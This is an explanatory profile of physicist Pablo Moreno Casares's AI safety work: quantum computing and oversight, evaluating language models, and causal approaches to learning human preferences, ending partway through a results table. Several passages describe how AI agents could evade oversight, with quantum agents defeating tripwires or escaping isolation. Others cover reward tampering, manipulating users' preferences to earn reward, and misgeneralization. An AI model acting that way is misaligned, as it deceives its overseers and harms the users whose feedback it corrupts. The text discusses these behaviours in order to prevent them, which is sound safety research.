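# Pablo Antonio Moreno Casares (PabloAMC) on AI safety careers and learning human preferences

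## Who is Pablo Antonio Moreno Casares, and what has he worked on?

Pablo Antonio Moreno Casares is a Spanish physicist who designs algorithms for quantum computers, which calculate with the states of quantum systems instead of ordinary bits. Since 2019 he has also written about AI safety, in research papers and, as PabloAMC, on the EA Forum and LessWrong, two websites that host much of the public argument about it.

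Effective altruism (EA) is a movement that uses evidence and reasoning to find the ways of doing the most good with money or a career. Its members pay for malaria nets and campaign against cages for hens, and many think reducing the risks from advanced AI matters at least as much. AI safety is research on keeping AI systems from doing serious harm, either because someone misuses them or because they pursue something nobody wanted.

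Moreno is mostly interested in the second danger. In a profile for the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with risks from powerful technologies, he argued that people cannot specify an advanced system's behaviour by hand and should not expect to write down its objectives either. One response is value learning, in which an AI system infers what people want and acts on that instead of being given a fixed objective. A household robot with the fixed objective of keeping the floor clear might throw away a half-finished jigsaw, whereas one that learns values would have to work out from what the family says and does that they want the jigsaw left there.

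Preference learning, a narrower topic, means training a model on people's choices or comparisons so that it predicts what they prefer. For example, researchers can show people pairs of chatbot answers, record which one they pick, and repeat this many thousands of times to train a reward model, which scores answers that no person has looked at. Such a model may predict badly in situations unlike its training data. By early 2022, Moreno had written two grant proposals for using causal models to try to address this weakness.

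Moreno's website lists a physics degree from the University of Extremadura (2017), a master's in mathematical and theoretical physics from Oxford (2018) and a doctorate in quantum algorithms from the Complutense University of Madrid (2023). He joined Xanadu, a quantum computing company, in September 2022, after weighing the job against a postdoc in AI safety earlier that year.

Moreno Casares probably works at Xanadu, which his own site lists as his current employer. The biography on his PabloAMC account still says he is finishing his doctorate, so it is years out of date. *All of PabloAMC's Comments + Replies*, the EA Forum's running list of his comments, includes an unsigned remark whose writer expects to start a job within a month at the EU AI Office, the European Commission's AI regulator. He may well have written it, but the list also includes other people's replies, and in comments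 from 2026 PabloAMC still calls quantum computing the field he works in.

The Universidad Complutense de Madrid lists eleven papers of his from 2020 to 2024. Eight are about quantum algorithms, for problems such as linear programming, protein folding, gravitational waves and battery materials. One of these presents TFermion, a software library that counts the resource-intensive operations a quantum chemistry calculation needs. Two more papers are about language models. The remaining paper, which he calls his coolest article, presents GradDFT, a library that applies machine learning to density functional theory, a standard method for computing how electrons behave in molecules and materials.

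### Why he thinks quantum computing matters little to AI safety

Moreno is a quantum algorithms researcher who wants to work on AI safety, but he has argued since his first paper on the subject that AI safety doesn't need quantum algorithms researchers. That paper is Sevilla and Moreno (2019), *Implications of Quantum Computing for Artificial Intelligence alignment research*, where "alignment" means getting AI systems to pursue what people intend. His co-author, Jaime Sevilla, was then a summer fellow at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute and later led the forecasting group Epoch AI. The two called the paper exploratory and warned that they might have missed something.

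They summarize quantum computing in three rules of thumb. The first, speedup, is that a quantum computer is at least as fast as a classical one and at most exponentially faster. The gain is usually only quadratic, which reduces a search of a million steps to about a thousand. The second, obfuscation, is that nobody can efficiently read a quantum computer's state while it runs, because quantum states cannot be copied and measuring one destroys part of it. Reconstructing the state requires repeated runs, and the number of runs grows exponentially with the number of qubits, the quantum counterparts of bits. The third, isolation, is that a quantum computer cannot interact with the outside world without its state becoming at least partly classical.

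Sevilla and Moreno's main conclusion, drawn from the speedup rule, is that researchers who design an agent's incentives can treat a quantum computer as a fast black box and think about its classical equivalent. Researchers typically formalise a problem first, then find a solution in theory, and only later make that solution fast. Sevilla and Moreno thought alignment was stuck at the formalising stage. They knew of no case where quantum computing had helped anyone formalise a problem; it had only sped up solving problems that were already properly stated. They add that a safety design was never safe if it fails as soon as the AI system gets exponentially more computing power.

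The possible exceptions they list all concern oversight, meaning the monitoring of a system that may or may not be safe. A tripwire that inspects an agent's internal state might fail on a quantum agent. Unreadable internals would also be less suspicious in a quantum agent, which may just be exploiting the speedup, than in a classical agent that starts encrypting its working for no reason. An overseer with a quantum computer could gain an advantage over an agent without one, for instance by checking in reasonable time what the agent would need exponential time to check, but they doubt that anyone could reliably keep the agent away from the hardware. They also reject the idea that isolation makes a quantum computer a natural box for a dangerous AI, because a process inside can get out by letting part of its state collapse.

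Their verdict therefore depends on the state of research in 2019, when they could say that most alignment work concerned incentives. Methods that read a model's internals would face the obfuscation problem if advanced AI ran on quantum hardware. In the comments under his post *Meditations on careers in AI Safety* (2022), Moreno said he was 95% sure that advanced AI would not use quantum computing, and thought it unlikely to matter for safety even if it did. His reason was that error correction slows quantum computers by some ten orders of magnitude, far more than a quadratic speedup makes up for on ordinary problems.

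*Focus beyond quadratic speedups for error-corrected quantum advantage* (Babbush, McClean and colleagues at Google, 2020) calculates when a quadratic speedup makes a quantum computer faster than a classical one. With such a speedup, the quantum computer calls a subroutine M times where the classical computer calls it M² times. If each call takes time t_C on the classical machine and t_Q on the quantum one, the total times are M² × t_C and M × t_Q. The quantum computer is faster only when M is larger than t_Q / t_C, which means it must run for longer than t_Q² / t_C. A slower quantum call therefore increases both the number of calls needed to break even and the time each one takes.

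The steps are also very slow. Qubits make errors so often that a useful machine has to spread each reliable qubit over many physical ones and check them continually. In the design Babbush and colleagues assume, one Toffoli gate (an elementary logic operation) takes about 170 microseconds, compared with a third of a nanosecond for one cycle of an ordinary processor. A subroutine of only 100 such gates takes 17 milliseconds on the quantum machine and 33 nanoseconds on the classical one, so the quantum computer needs about half a million calls over 2.4 hours to catch up.

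That break-even time is optimistic because it assumes a single classical core and an implausibly small subroutine. Search and optimisation are easy to split across processors, and if the classical side uses 3,000 of them, the break-even time rises to about a year. For a real algorithm, simulated annealing on a problem with 512 variables, a step takes 440 milliseconds on the quantum computer and 7 nanoseconds on the classical one, and breaking even takes 320 days even against a single core. Most problems of that size need far fewer steps than it takes to break even, so the classical machine would finish long before then.

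Moreno's "10 orders of magnitude" matches a figure in the same paper, though he uses it a little loosely. Babbush and colleagues get ten orders by multiplying hardware by time. One error-corrected quantum gate takes more than ten qubit-seconds, while a classical gate takes a few transistors for under a nanosecond. In time alone, the gap in their examples is six to eight orders. This smaller gap doesn't make the quadratic speedup practical, since the break-even times above already use it, and the authors find that making the gates more than ten times faster wouldn't be enough either.

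The argument does not apply to larger speedups. If the classical machine needed M⁴ calls instead of M², the same formula would put break-even for the 100-gate subroutine at a little over a second. Exponential speedups do even better, and quantum computers have them for simulating quantum systems such as molecules. Moreno likewise thinks quantum computing will be good for chemistry and materials, as distinct from AI.

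Mantas Mazeika, another commenter under the 2022 post, suggested that Moreno could probably contribute a lot to AI safety by staying in quantum computing, because the community needed people to think about its effect on advanced AI. When Moreno replied with the error-correction argument, Mazeika said that his point was about what a superintelligence could do with a quantum computer, rather than whether quantum computing would help to build advanced AI. He asked whether it would forecast better, whether a quantum version of AlphaFold, the AI system that predicts protein structures, would greatly outperform the original, and whether exponential speedups might extend to complex systems in general.

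Moreno answered, with a smiley, that it would be an AI "very capable of chemistry". By chemistry he meant simulating electrons. He said proteins behave almost classically, which is why AlphaFold works so well without quantum hardware, and he pointed to a paper of his own that found quantum computing would probably bring no great gain there. He also cited results suggesting that quantum neural networks are unlikely to learn ordinary data more efficiently than classical ones, but granted that this was "a bit too much in the air yet". He had only an intuition about complex systems in general, which was that quantum computing would not give an advantage.

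This seems to answer most of Mazeika's list well, but it addresses the underlying worry only weakly. An AI system with a large lead in chemistry is not obviously harmless, and Sevilla and Moreno had left open whether quantum materials science might lead to better conventional computers, and so to more capable AI. The disagreement is about whether somebody should work on this full time. Moreno thought that one to three hours a month would be enough for him to keep watch, and that with his background he could catch up quickly if he was wrong.

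### Testing language models with José Hernández-Orallo

His published work on AI itself is about evaluation, or how to find out what a system can do and when it will fail. He started on it through an internship with José Hernández-Orallo, a professor who works in Valencia and Cambridge and has long studied how to measure machine intelligence.

Moreno Casares is the first author of *How General-Purpose Is a Language Model?*, a 2022 study with Loe and other colleagues. They objected that impressive results with language models usually came from hand-picked tasks and carefully tuned prompts, and they wanted to know whether an ordinary person gains anything by using the model. So they compared how long a task takes and how good the result is when a person works alone and when they use the model. The time with the model included thinking up a prompt, adapting it to the case in hand, finding the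 answer in the output and judging whether it was any good.

They recruited volunteers online and split them at random into two groups. The 36 people in the first group wrote prompts for GPT-3, at the time OpenAI's best-known model, and later rated its responses. The 34 in the second did the same tasks unaided. The four tasks, with three cases each, were working out discounted prices, emailing a customer about an investment, proposing a recipe from given ingredients, and writing a song for a two-year-old. They converted the usefulness ratings into a "loss" from 0 (best) to 1 (worst).

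| Task | Loss with GPT-3 | Loss unaided | Median effort |
|---|---|---|---|
| Discounted prices | 0.61 | 0.31 | Higher with GPT-3 |
| Customer email | 0.59 | 0.38 | Higher with GPT-3 |
| Recipe | 0.35 | 0.35 | Higher with GPT-3 |
| Song lyrics | 0.47 | 0.47 | No clear difference |

So people were better off without the model on three of the four tasks. Volunteers rated their own results, which may have made the unaided group look better than it was, and devising a prompt would be a smaller share of the work for someone with three hundred emails to write instead of three. GPT-3 is also long obsolete, and the authors expected the result to change as models improved.

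The more durable part of the paper is its division of alignment into intent, understanding and competence. When a model fails, the method uses the easiest cases to work out which of the last two is missing. A system that understands the instruction but lacks skill should do well on those cases and get worse as they get harder. On discounted prices, GPT-3 had an average loss of 0.71 on the case a researcher rated easiest, so it often had not understood what people were asking for. The other three tasks showed no clear trend, and there the method could not tell the two failures apart. *Your Prompt is My Command* (Schellaert, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues, 2023), which Moreno co-authored, extended the same idea to models that handle images as well as text. In that paper, a system is only as general as it is effective for a particular user's tasks and way of prompting.

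The largest of these projects is *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues, 2025). Moreno is in the middle of a list of 25 authors, so the paper is weaker evidence of his own ideas than the 2022 study. It addresses the problem that a model's average score is little help in predicting whether it will get the next question right. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese reasoning model, scored 79.8% on a well-known mathematics competition, but nobody can predict from that figure alone which problems it will miss.

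Zhou and colleagues first wrote 18 rubrics for rating questions. Each rubric grades, from 0 to 5 and above, how much a question demands of one thing, such as logical reasoning, knowledge of natural science, or understanding what other people believe. A language model applied the rubrics to 16,108 questions from 63 tasks, and the researchers checked its grades against human ones. They then ran 15 language models on the questions to find the level of demand each model can handle on each scale. Comparing a model's abilities with a question's demands predicts whether the model will answer correctly. In the paper's toy example, a system with abilities (1, 2, 4, 2) should fail a question with demands (0, 4, 1, 0), because the question demands 4 on the second scale and the system's ability there is only 2.

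The predictions were more accurate than those of methods that learn from the text of the questions without the scales, most clearly on tasks and benchmarks that the predictor had not been trained on. The profiles also showed that many benchmarks do not measure what their designers claimed, because they demand other abilities as well or lack questions at some levels of difficulty. The models' knowledge depended mostly on their size, while training them to reason at length improved their logic, mathematics and, more surprisingly, modelling of other minds. *Scales++* (2025), by other researchers, uses 16 of the scales to choose small subsets of questions, so that testing a model takes less computing.

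### Outreach, and the community in Spain

Moreno also worked on bringing people into the field. He took part in two AI Safety Camps, programmes in which newcomers try out a research project in a team, and worked part-time in communications for FAR.AI, a nonprofit that does safety research. When Antb wrote in *Looking for Spanish AI Alignment Researchers* that there seemed to be no academic alignment research in Spain, Moreno replied with everyone he could think of: Sevilla, Hernández-Orallo, two Spaniards working full time on alignment at FAR.AI and Redwood Research, and a couple of professors at the Carlos III University in Madrid who might be friendly to the subject. He advised anyone who wanted to stay in the country to join Hernández-Orallo's group, and offered an introduction.

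In 2022, Moreno Casares planned to do a postdoc abroad and then return to Spain to build a small AI safety hub. At least one professor there was already interested.

The wider effective altruism movement in Spain is still small, and Williams, Brennan and Lara, organisers in Madrid and Barcelona, call it fairly underdeveloped. They write that Pablo Melchor and others launched the Madrid group in 2018, Pablo Villalobos helped revive it from 2024, and Pablo Rosado and Melanie Brennan relaunched the Barcelona group in 2023. None of these three Pablos is Moreno Casares. The organisers also describe a 2025 retreat that drew 22 people from across the country. Its one-to-one meetings went poorly, they think because too few participants worked on the same problem, or on any EA cause at all. This lesson is relevant to Moreno's plan. They hoped to hold a national summit in 2026.

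Moreno's own posts have meanwhile shifted to animal welfare. In *Why I struggle to donate to animal welfare charities* (2026), he admits that paying for protests and lobbying does not move him, though he believes such campaigns work. He says he has begun giving to the Good Food Institute, which promotes alternatives to conventional meat. In comments that year, he defends a market model he built for cultivated meat, which companies grow from animal cells, and estimates that this meat could never cost less than about a third of the price of chicken.

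## What did he propose for learning human preferences?

In his two grant proposals, Moreno wanted AI systems to learn why people prefer one thing to another, not only which things they prefer. According to LessWrong's *Causality* page, he published his proposal to the Future of Life Institute on 13 November 2021 and his proposal to Open Philanthropy, a large AI safety grant-maker now called Coefficient Giving, on 11 January 2022.

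The earlier proposal is mostly about agents' incentives, meaning what an AI system stands to gain from doing. PabloAMC (2021), in *A FLI postdoctoral grant application*, called it a compilation of "half-baked research ideas". The Open Philanthropy proposal is narrower and better developed. It asks whether an AI system can learn a causal model of what people want, and plans a postdoc on the question with Victor Veitch at the University of Chicago. He wrote it for Open Philanthropy's *Request for proposals for projects in AI alignment*, which offered up to $1 million over two years. The funder hoped to prevent failures such as "competent misgeneralization", in which a system does what people want in training but skilfully pursues something else in new situations.

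### How a preference model learns the wrong thing

Suppose people compare pairs of chatbot answers, and the better answer is also the longer one in 90% of the pairs. A reward model that scores answers only by length picks the better answer 90% of the time, so its developers may well be satisfied. If they then use it on a chatbot that pads its weak answers, so that the better answer is the longer one in only 20% of pairs, the model will be right only 20% of the time, which is worse than chance.

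More test data of the original kind wouldn't reveal the error, because length correlates with quality there too. To find it, researchers have to vary length while holding quality fixed, for example by padding an answer with sentences that add nothing. The model gives the padded answer a higher score, although readers like it no better than the original. This also happens outside toy examples. *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning* describes reward models that had minimal error on test data and still failed in unfamiliar situations.

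The padding test is an example of an intervention, and structural causal models are the standard way to reason about those. Such a model consists of variables and equations that say which variables directly determine which others. Pearl and Bareinboim (2014), in *External Validity*, also include background factors, written u, for everything outside the model that affects the variables in it. A model of the chatbot example could have four equations:

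knowledge = f₁(u₁)
quality = f₂(knowledge, u₂)
length = f₃(knowledge, u₃)
approval = f₄(quality, u₄)

So writers who know the subject give better and longer answers, while readers care only about quality. Length does not appear in the last equation, so under these equations changing length alone does not affect approval.

An intervention, written do(x), sets a variable to a value from outside. To work out the effect of do(length = 500 words), one replaces the equation for length with "length = 500" and leaves the other equations unchanged. Approval stays the same. Approval is more likely given an observed length of 500 words than given do(length = 500), because a long answer is a sign that the writer knew the subject, and therefore that the answer is good.

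Knowledge is a confounder here, meaning a variable, often unobserved, that influences both a supposed cause (length) and its supposed effect (approval). If researchers set the length of every answer at random, length would no longer depend on knowledge, and the reward model that looks only at length would be right about half the time.

All this assumes that somebody has already chosen the variables. A chatbot answer, for example, is a string of words with no separate variable for quality. Causal representation learning is an attempt to learn high-level causal variables, and the relations between them, from raw data such as images or text.

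### The argument for a causal model of preferences

Moreno thought value learning was promising but had two weaknesses. People's preferences are hard to infer, and even a system given the right objective may instead learn something that only correlates with it in training. He saw a more robust way of inferring preferences as an answer to both.

Moreno started by assuming that preferences have causal structure. For example, someone may like an answer because it is accurate, and care about accuracy because they have to act on the answer. He believed that people understand the world through something like causal models, with high-level variables that an AI system might be able to learn too. He called this a relatively large assumption, and thought the models might have to allow for psychological biases.

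If he is right about that, a model that captures the structure should perform better under distribution shift, which is when people use a model in situations that differ from those it was trained on. When the chatbot started padding its answers, the equation for length changed but the equation for approval didn't, so a reward model that had learned the equation for approval would still work. Carey, Fox and Everitt (2023) also argue, more generally, in *Towards Causal Foundations of Safe AI* that distribution shifts often come from changes in a few causal mechanisms while the rest stay the same.

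Moreno thought this mattered especially for advanced AI, because such a system would change the world in which it had to apply what it had learned. He wrote that non-causal representations were "almost certainly doomed to fail" outside their training conditions. This seems too strong, because a correlation can survive in a new setting, and a causal model will also fail if people start to want different things. In a third version of the agenda, from January 2023, he was more careful and expected robustness only if the causal mechanisms stayed unchanged.

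He also expected that if a model represented length and accuracy as separate variables, people could see which one it was using and correct that part. He thought a causal model of preferences would let researchers use existing methods to work out whether an agent has an incentive to interfere with those preferences.

Moreno wanted to supplement ordinary machine learning with causal inference, not replace it. He admitted that causal inference is demanding, so he imagined a system that would use it in new situations and otherwise rely on less demanding methods. He gave at least a 25% chance, "with a lot of uncertainty", that causal representation learning would become an important part of future general-purpose agents. If it did, he hoped it would be easy to repurpose for value learning. If the techniques worked well for the world in general but not for human preferences, he would conclude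 that value learning itself was probably doomed.

### The four projects

He divided the work into four projects, each of which could become a publication.

His most concrete proposal was to repeat the Atari experiments that Paul Christiano and colleagues published in 2017. In those experiments, people compared short clips of an agent playing a video game, and the agent learned to play by maximising the score from a reward model trained on their choices. Moreno wanted to do the same with causal representations and compare the performance. He would then modify the games to see whether the system could reuse what it had learned and adapt quickly when people's feedback pointed to a different objective. This is a good place to start because the original experiments provide a baseline. By 2023 he suggested beginning with even simpler environments, such as small grid-like worlds in which the system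 can observe everything except the person's preferences.

Another project was about features that occur together in the training data. A system could separate them interactively by asking people about cases where one appears without the other. In the answer-length example, it might ask people to compare good short answers with bad long ones. Moreno noted in the Future of Life Institute proposal that we should not expect to recover a causal structure from observation alone, so the practical problem is to choose the interventions that reveal the most for the least effort.

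He also hoped to extract one causal representation from people's behaviour and another from their language, and match the two. The data could come from people describing video games as they play them. A system trained on both would ideally explain in plain language why a player takes one action and not another. Moreno considered this the hardest of the four, because learning without labels often fails to separate concepts, though a few labels can be enough. Hwang et al., in *Causally Robust Reward Learning from Reason-Augmented Preference Feedback*, have since tried something similar by combining people's preferences with the reasons they give.

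The remaining project was to train agents that have no incentive to tamper with the feedback they receive. The Open Philanthropy proposal has only a sentence on how to do this, but it is a central topic of the earlier proposal.

### Incentives and reward tampering

The Future of Life Institute proposal builds on the work of the Causal Incentives Working Group, whose members include Ryan Carey and Tom Everitt. Its main tool is the causal influence diagram, a causal graph with added nodes for an agent's decisions and goals. Carey and colleagues introduce it with the example of a garden sprinkler, which, like rain, affects whether the grass is green. In an ordinary causal graph, the sprinkler comes on with one fixed probability when it rains and another when it doesn't, whereas in an influence diagram an agent observes the weather and decides whether to turn on the sprinkler.

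Researchers can use such a diagram to find things that an agent might gain from influencing, including things its designers wanted it to leave alone. One of the group's examples is a system that recommends content and gets a reward that depends on the user's preferences:

recommendation → preferences → reward

The system can earn more reward by learning what the user likes, or by changing the user's tastes to something easier to supply. If every optimal strategy involves influencing the user's preferences in order to get the reward, the system has what the group calls an instrumental control incentive. The arrows show only that such an incentive is possible. Whether it exists depends on how much recommendations shift people's tastes and how much reward each taste brings.

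Moreno was particularly interested in reward tampering, in which an agent gets a high reward by interfering with how it is rewarded, without doing the task. For example, a cleaning robot that earns a reward whenever its camera shows a clear floor could rewrite the program that calculates the reward, which is reward function tampering. It could also tape a photograph of a clear floor over the camera, which is tampering with the reward function's input. Moreno puts manipulation of people in the second category, since an agent that learns from someone's feedback might make that person more predictable to get more reward.

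Everitt and others had already designed agents to avoid these problems. One agent evaluates every plan with its current reward function, so it gives a plan to replace that function no credit for the higher scores the replacement would produce. Another, the "uninfluenceable" agent, treats people's preferences as facts it must discover and cannot change, which gives it a reason to make people's behaviour more informative about what they really want.

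Both designs need a well-defined causal model, and Moreno was concerned about where it would come from, since nobody can observe preferences directly. He suggested that designers give the agent a rough initial graph, with a node for human preferences, and let the agent refine it by interacting with people or by learning from language. He acknowledged that this left out the method for learning the values, which he tried to supply two months later in the Open Philanthropy proposal.

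He also wanted to infer an agent's incentives from its behaviour. Most existing research started from a known causal graph, which he thought might be too much to assume. He proposed causal versions of inverse reinforcement learning, which infers an agent's goal from what it does. These versions would also recover the agent's model of the world as a causal graph. But the graph's nodes would have no labels, and working out what they stand for would require the kind of research used to interpret neural networks.

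### Using causal findings in new settings

Someone who has found an agent's incentives in one environment still needs to know whether they will be the same in another. This is a question of transportability: the conditions under which researchers can use a causal finding from one setting in another. Pearl and Bareinboim consider the case where researchers can run experiments in the original population but can only observe the new one. When the two populations differ only in how common some characteristic z is, and the intervention does not affect z, the formula is:

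P*(y|do(x)) = Σ_z P(y|do(x), z) P*(z)

Here P stands for probabilities in the original population, P* for probabilities in the new one, x for the intervention and y for the outcome. The formula weights the effect of x within each group, as measured in the experiment, by that group's share of the new population.

As an example with invented numbers, let x be giving detailed answers, y the user's approval and z whether the user is a novice or an expert. Suppose an experiment finds that 80% of novices and 30% of experts approve of detailed answers. If 75% of the original users are novices, overall approval is 0.8 × 0.75 + 0.3 × 0.25 = 0.675. If only 25% of the new users are novices, it is 0.8 × 0.25 + 0.3 × 0.75 = 0.425. A developer who applied the original figure to the new users would wrongly expect most of them to approve of detailed answers. With the formula, the developer can correct the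 figure without another experiment by finding out what share of the new users are experts.

To see where it comes from, write s for whatever makes the new population different, so that P*(y|do(x)) means P(y|do(x), s). Splitting this into groups gives:

Σ_z P(y|do(x), z, s) P(z|do(x), s)

Novices react to detail the same way in both populations, and experts also react the same way in both, so s drops out of the first term. Detailed answers do not turn novices into experts, so do(x) drops out of the second, leaving P(z|s), or P*(z). Moreno relied on a theorem in Pearl's *The Do-Calculus Revisited* (2012) that generalizes this reasoning. Researchers can transport a causal relation if they can rearrange it until s appears only in terms without "do". They then get the terms with "do" from experiments in the old setting and the terms with s from observations in the new one.

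Other differences between populations require other formulas. *A General Algorithm for Deciding Transportability of Experimental Results* (2013) calls the simple reweighting above "recalibration". In "direct transport", the original result applies unchanged, as it would if the new users described their expertise differently but included the same share of real experts. "Weighted recalibration" is for cases where the intervention affects z, such as when z is the time people spend reading. The paper also presents an algorithm that determines whether any valid formula exists for a given causal diagram.

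The method's weakness is its assumption about what stays the same. If the new experts are busier than the old ones and dislike detail even more, the 30% figure is wrong for them, and counting them will not reveal the error. Moreno wrote that a system would be safe if researchers could prove that its incentives remain aligned in a new environment. That claim is too strong, because such a proof covers only what is in the diagram, and a system with good incentives can still make serious mistakes.

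### Finding the variables with CAUSAL-REP

Moreno singled out CAUSAL-REP as a method for learning the variables themselves. Wang and Jordan (2021) tested it on images and text in *Desiderata for Representation Learning*. Their running example is a set of photographs that people have labelled by animal. Dogs often appear on grass, so a neural network may learn to use grass to predict the label "dog". But adding grass to a picture will not make people label it "dog", while adding a dog's face will. Wang and Jordan therefore look for features that are sufficient causes of the label.

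They also want the features to be necessary, so that the representation contains nothing redundant. For example, if every dog had four legs, then once a network had detected a dog's face, detecting the legs would add no information.

Pearl gives exact definitions of both ideas. Let the feature Z and the label Y each be 1 if present and 0 if absent. The probability of sufficiency is the chance that Y would become 1 under do(Z = 1), among cases where both are in fact 0. The probability of necessity is the chance that Y would become 0 under do(Z = 0), among cases where both are in fact 1. For grass, do(Z = 1) means changing the pixels so that grass appears while the overall design of the picture stays fixed. Wang and Jordan call this design C and treat it as a hidden common cause that makes the pixels vary together.

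Moreno summarises the method in three steps:

1. Fit a statistical model that infers C from each image, and make sure that the image determines C almost exactly.
2. Train a neural network to extract features from the image, by maximising a lower bound on the probability that they are necessary and sufficient for the label.
3. Fit a model that predicts the label from these features and C, and use it on new data.

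CAUSAL-REP needs only a single set of observations, whereas many similar methods need data from several environments. This makes it attractive for preference learning, where developers may have just one large collection of comparisons. Wang and Jordan found that it avoided spurious features better than standard methods did. However, the method assumes that nothing hidden influences both the image and its label. That is reasonable when people label a photograph by looking at it, but much less so for chatbot conversations, where a user's goals affect both what they ask and which answer they like.

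Wang and Jordan also show how to measure whether learned features are disentangled, meaning that each represents a separate thing. If two features do not affect each other, any value of one can occur with any value of the other, so a scatter plot of the two should fill a rectangle. The features may still be correlated. In the answer-length example, most good answers are long, but some good ones are short and some bad ones are long, so every corner of the rectangle contains some answers. If short good answers never occurred, one corner would be empty. Developers can penalise empty regions during training to make the features more disentangled.

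Moreno pointed out that the proof shows that disentangled features fill the rectangle, but not that features that fill it are disentangled. He considered this research especially important for his plan because, if a model spreads human preferences over several nodes, its designers will find it very difficult to make sure that the agent has no incentive to influence one of them.

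## Do the objections and later research support the causal approach?

Moreno himself listed several weaknesses of the causal approach. In the Open Philanthropy proposal, he wrote that causal inference quickly becomes intractable, even when somebody supplies the causal model. The causal methods of the time also did worse than ordinary machine learning on most standard tasks. He also cited a 2019 result by Locatello and others on how hard it is to separate concepts without labels.

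He thought that some neural networks could do part of the causal reasoning more efficiently. On performance, he could say only that prominent researchers such as Yoshua Bengio and Bernhard Schölkopf were betting on the field. He called his assumption about how people think an "educated guess". He estimated at least a 25% chance that the techniques would become important, which was fairly modest given these uncertainties.

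He added more limitations a year later in *Causal Representation Learning as a Technique to Prevent Goal Misgeneralization* (2023), the third version of his agenda. If two features always occur together, no method can separate them. The research might also speed up AI capabilities more than it helps safety. And an agent that has learned what people want may not pursue it. This last limitation seems the most serious, because even a perfect model of people's preferences would not remove it, and the later experiments on reward models do not test it.

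### The comments on LessWrong

The most expert criticism came from Ilya Shpitser of Johns Hopkins University, whom PIRSA's archive of recorded seminars lists as a speaker on causal inference (*Talks by Ilya Shpitser*). *All of IlyaShpitser's Comments + Replies* includes his exchange with Moreno. Shpitser thought the label "causal representation learning" was too vague, because a well-known overview of the field covers many problems he considered fairly unrelated. Moreno agreed, and said he mostly meant learning causal variables and using them in reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns by trial and error from rewards. Shpitser also advised him to read classical causal inference, saying that machine learning researchers were reinventing a lot of it, often badly. Moreno said he would have to catch up on quite a few things if he got the grant.

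They disagreed more about which problems are causal. For Shpitser, a problem is causal when we have data on one distribution but want to know about a larger one. For example, we might have data on the answers chatbots happen to write, and want to know what people would choose if somebody changed only the length. He said many problems that look causal turn out not to be once they are formalised properly. He argued that ordinary reinforcement learning is not causal because the agent chooses its own actions, so there is no confounding, meaning that nothing hidden influences both the action and the result. In his view, ordinary prediction isn't causal either, but adapting a model to a new domain and coping with a change in the mix of inputs are.

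This helps Moreno's case more than it hurts it, since using a reward model to score new kinds of answers involves such a change. But it also suggests that only one part of his Atari plan, modifying the games after training, is clearly causal.

Moreno had also said that causal methods would be useful because AI will probably cause changes that nobody has foreseen. Shpitser replied that predicting something you have no data on is more or less impossible. Moreno conceded that he had been inaccurate and said he meant transportability. This is a much weaker claim, because transportability requires someone to say in advance what differs in the new setting and what stays the same, so it can't help with changes that nobody has foreseen.

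Later research on a related question also gives only partial answers. Bellot, Richens and Everitt, in *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, ask what an AI system's past behaviour reveals about how it will act after a specified change in its environment. They call the system "weakly predictable" if at least one action is provably worse than another in the system's own judgment. An observer can then rule out the worse action, but may not know which of the others the system will take.

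Moreno also replied to Shpitser that value learning might be causal because preferences, which nobody can observe, can act as confounders. He pointed to research on imitation learning, where a learner copies a demonstrator who may be reacting to something the learner cannot see.

Koen Holtman, another commenter, was unsure which sub-problem Moreno wanted to address and asked whether it was learning the human reward function causally. He suggested some reading, including his own speculation that counterfactuals (what would have happened if something had been different) could play a major part in defining human values. Moreno named the literature he knew best but didn't answer the question. The question was fair, because the proposal covered learning preferences, explaining behaviour in language and designing incentives, and progress on one would not necessarily help with the others. Most of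 the relevant research since then has been about learning preferences.

### Confounding in reward models

Kobalczyk and van der Schaar (2025), in *Preference Learning for AI Alignment*, treat preference data like data from a medical study, with the prompt and the two answers as the treatment and the person's choice as the outcome. They use this analogy to work out when a reward model's predictions can be read causally. One condition is that nothing unobserved influences both which answers people see and which they prefer. Another is that every combination of relevant features has some chance of appearing in the data.

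The first condition easily fails when people write their own prompts. In one of their examples, expertise is a confounder because medical experts ask about niche topics, get answers full of jargon, and also like detailed answers more than other users do. Moreno had raised a similar possibility in one sentence of his reply to Shpitser, but Kobalczyk and van der Schaar work it out and test it. They also point out that people want different things even without confounding, so a model of average preferences may serve some groups badly.

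To test the second condition, they took a public dataset that scores answers for truthfulness and for following instructions. They generated preferences by formula, weighting truthfulness at one quarter and instruction-following at three quarters, and trained ordinary reward models without showing them the scores. When the two features were uncorrelated in training, the models chose correctly in 69.3% of familiar cases and 64.5% of cases where the features were negatively correlated. With a training correlation of 0.9, the figures were 67.6% and 57.8%. Accuracy barely changed on the familiar cases but fell nearly halfway to chance on the negatively correlated ones. The correlation in the full dataset is 0.63, so this problem also occurs outside artificial cases.

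Their test of confounding used two groups of simulated judges, one that valued helpfulness and one that valued harmlessness. In the most extreme version, the first group saw only ordinary requests for help and the second saw only prompts meant to elicit harmful behaviour. The researchers then tested how well three models could predict each group's preferences on the other group's prompts. All three scored below 55%, including two with designs inspired by causal reasoning. When the training data included some judgments from both groups on both types of prompt, every model improved, and those two did best.

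Kobalczyk and van der Schaar conclude that improving model design has inherent limits, and that researchers should deliberately vary the features of answers when they collect data. This is good evidence for Moreno's project on asking people about cases where two features that usually occur together do not. It is weaker evidence for causal representation learning, which helped only when the data already contained some of those cases.

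### Adding people's reasons

Another way to tell causes from correlates is to ask people why they chose what they did. Hwang et al. do this for robots in a method called ReCouPLe. A neural network turns a clip of a robot's behaviour into a list of numbers, φ, and a language model does the same for the task, θ, and for the stated reason, ψ. The reward is the product φ·θ. ReCouPLe splits φ into a part that points in the direction of the reason and a remainder:

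φ_reason = (φ·ψ / ψ·ψ) ψ
φ_rest = φ − φ_reason

For example, if φ = (3, 4), ψ = (1, 0) and θ = (1, 1), the total reward is 7, with 3 from the part that matches the reason and 4 from the rest. Training pushes the matching part to account for people's choices. In the stricter version, training also pushes the rest to give both clips the same reward.

Hwang et al. tested this on simulated robots that had to handle the larger of two cubes. In training, the larger cube was always red in two of the tasks and always blue in the other two. They then swapped the colours. The table shows how often a reward model trained on all four tasks preferred the right clip after the swap, with either numerical data about the scene or images as input.

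| Task | Ordinary model, numerical data | ReCouPLe, numerical data | Ordinary model, images | ReCouPLe, images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pick | 71% | 77% | 53% | 96% |
| Push | 100% | 100% | 87% | 100% |
| Place | 84% | 88% | 83% | 100% |
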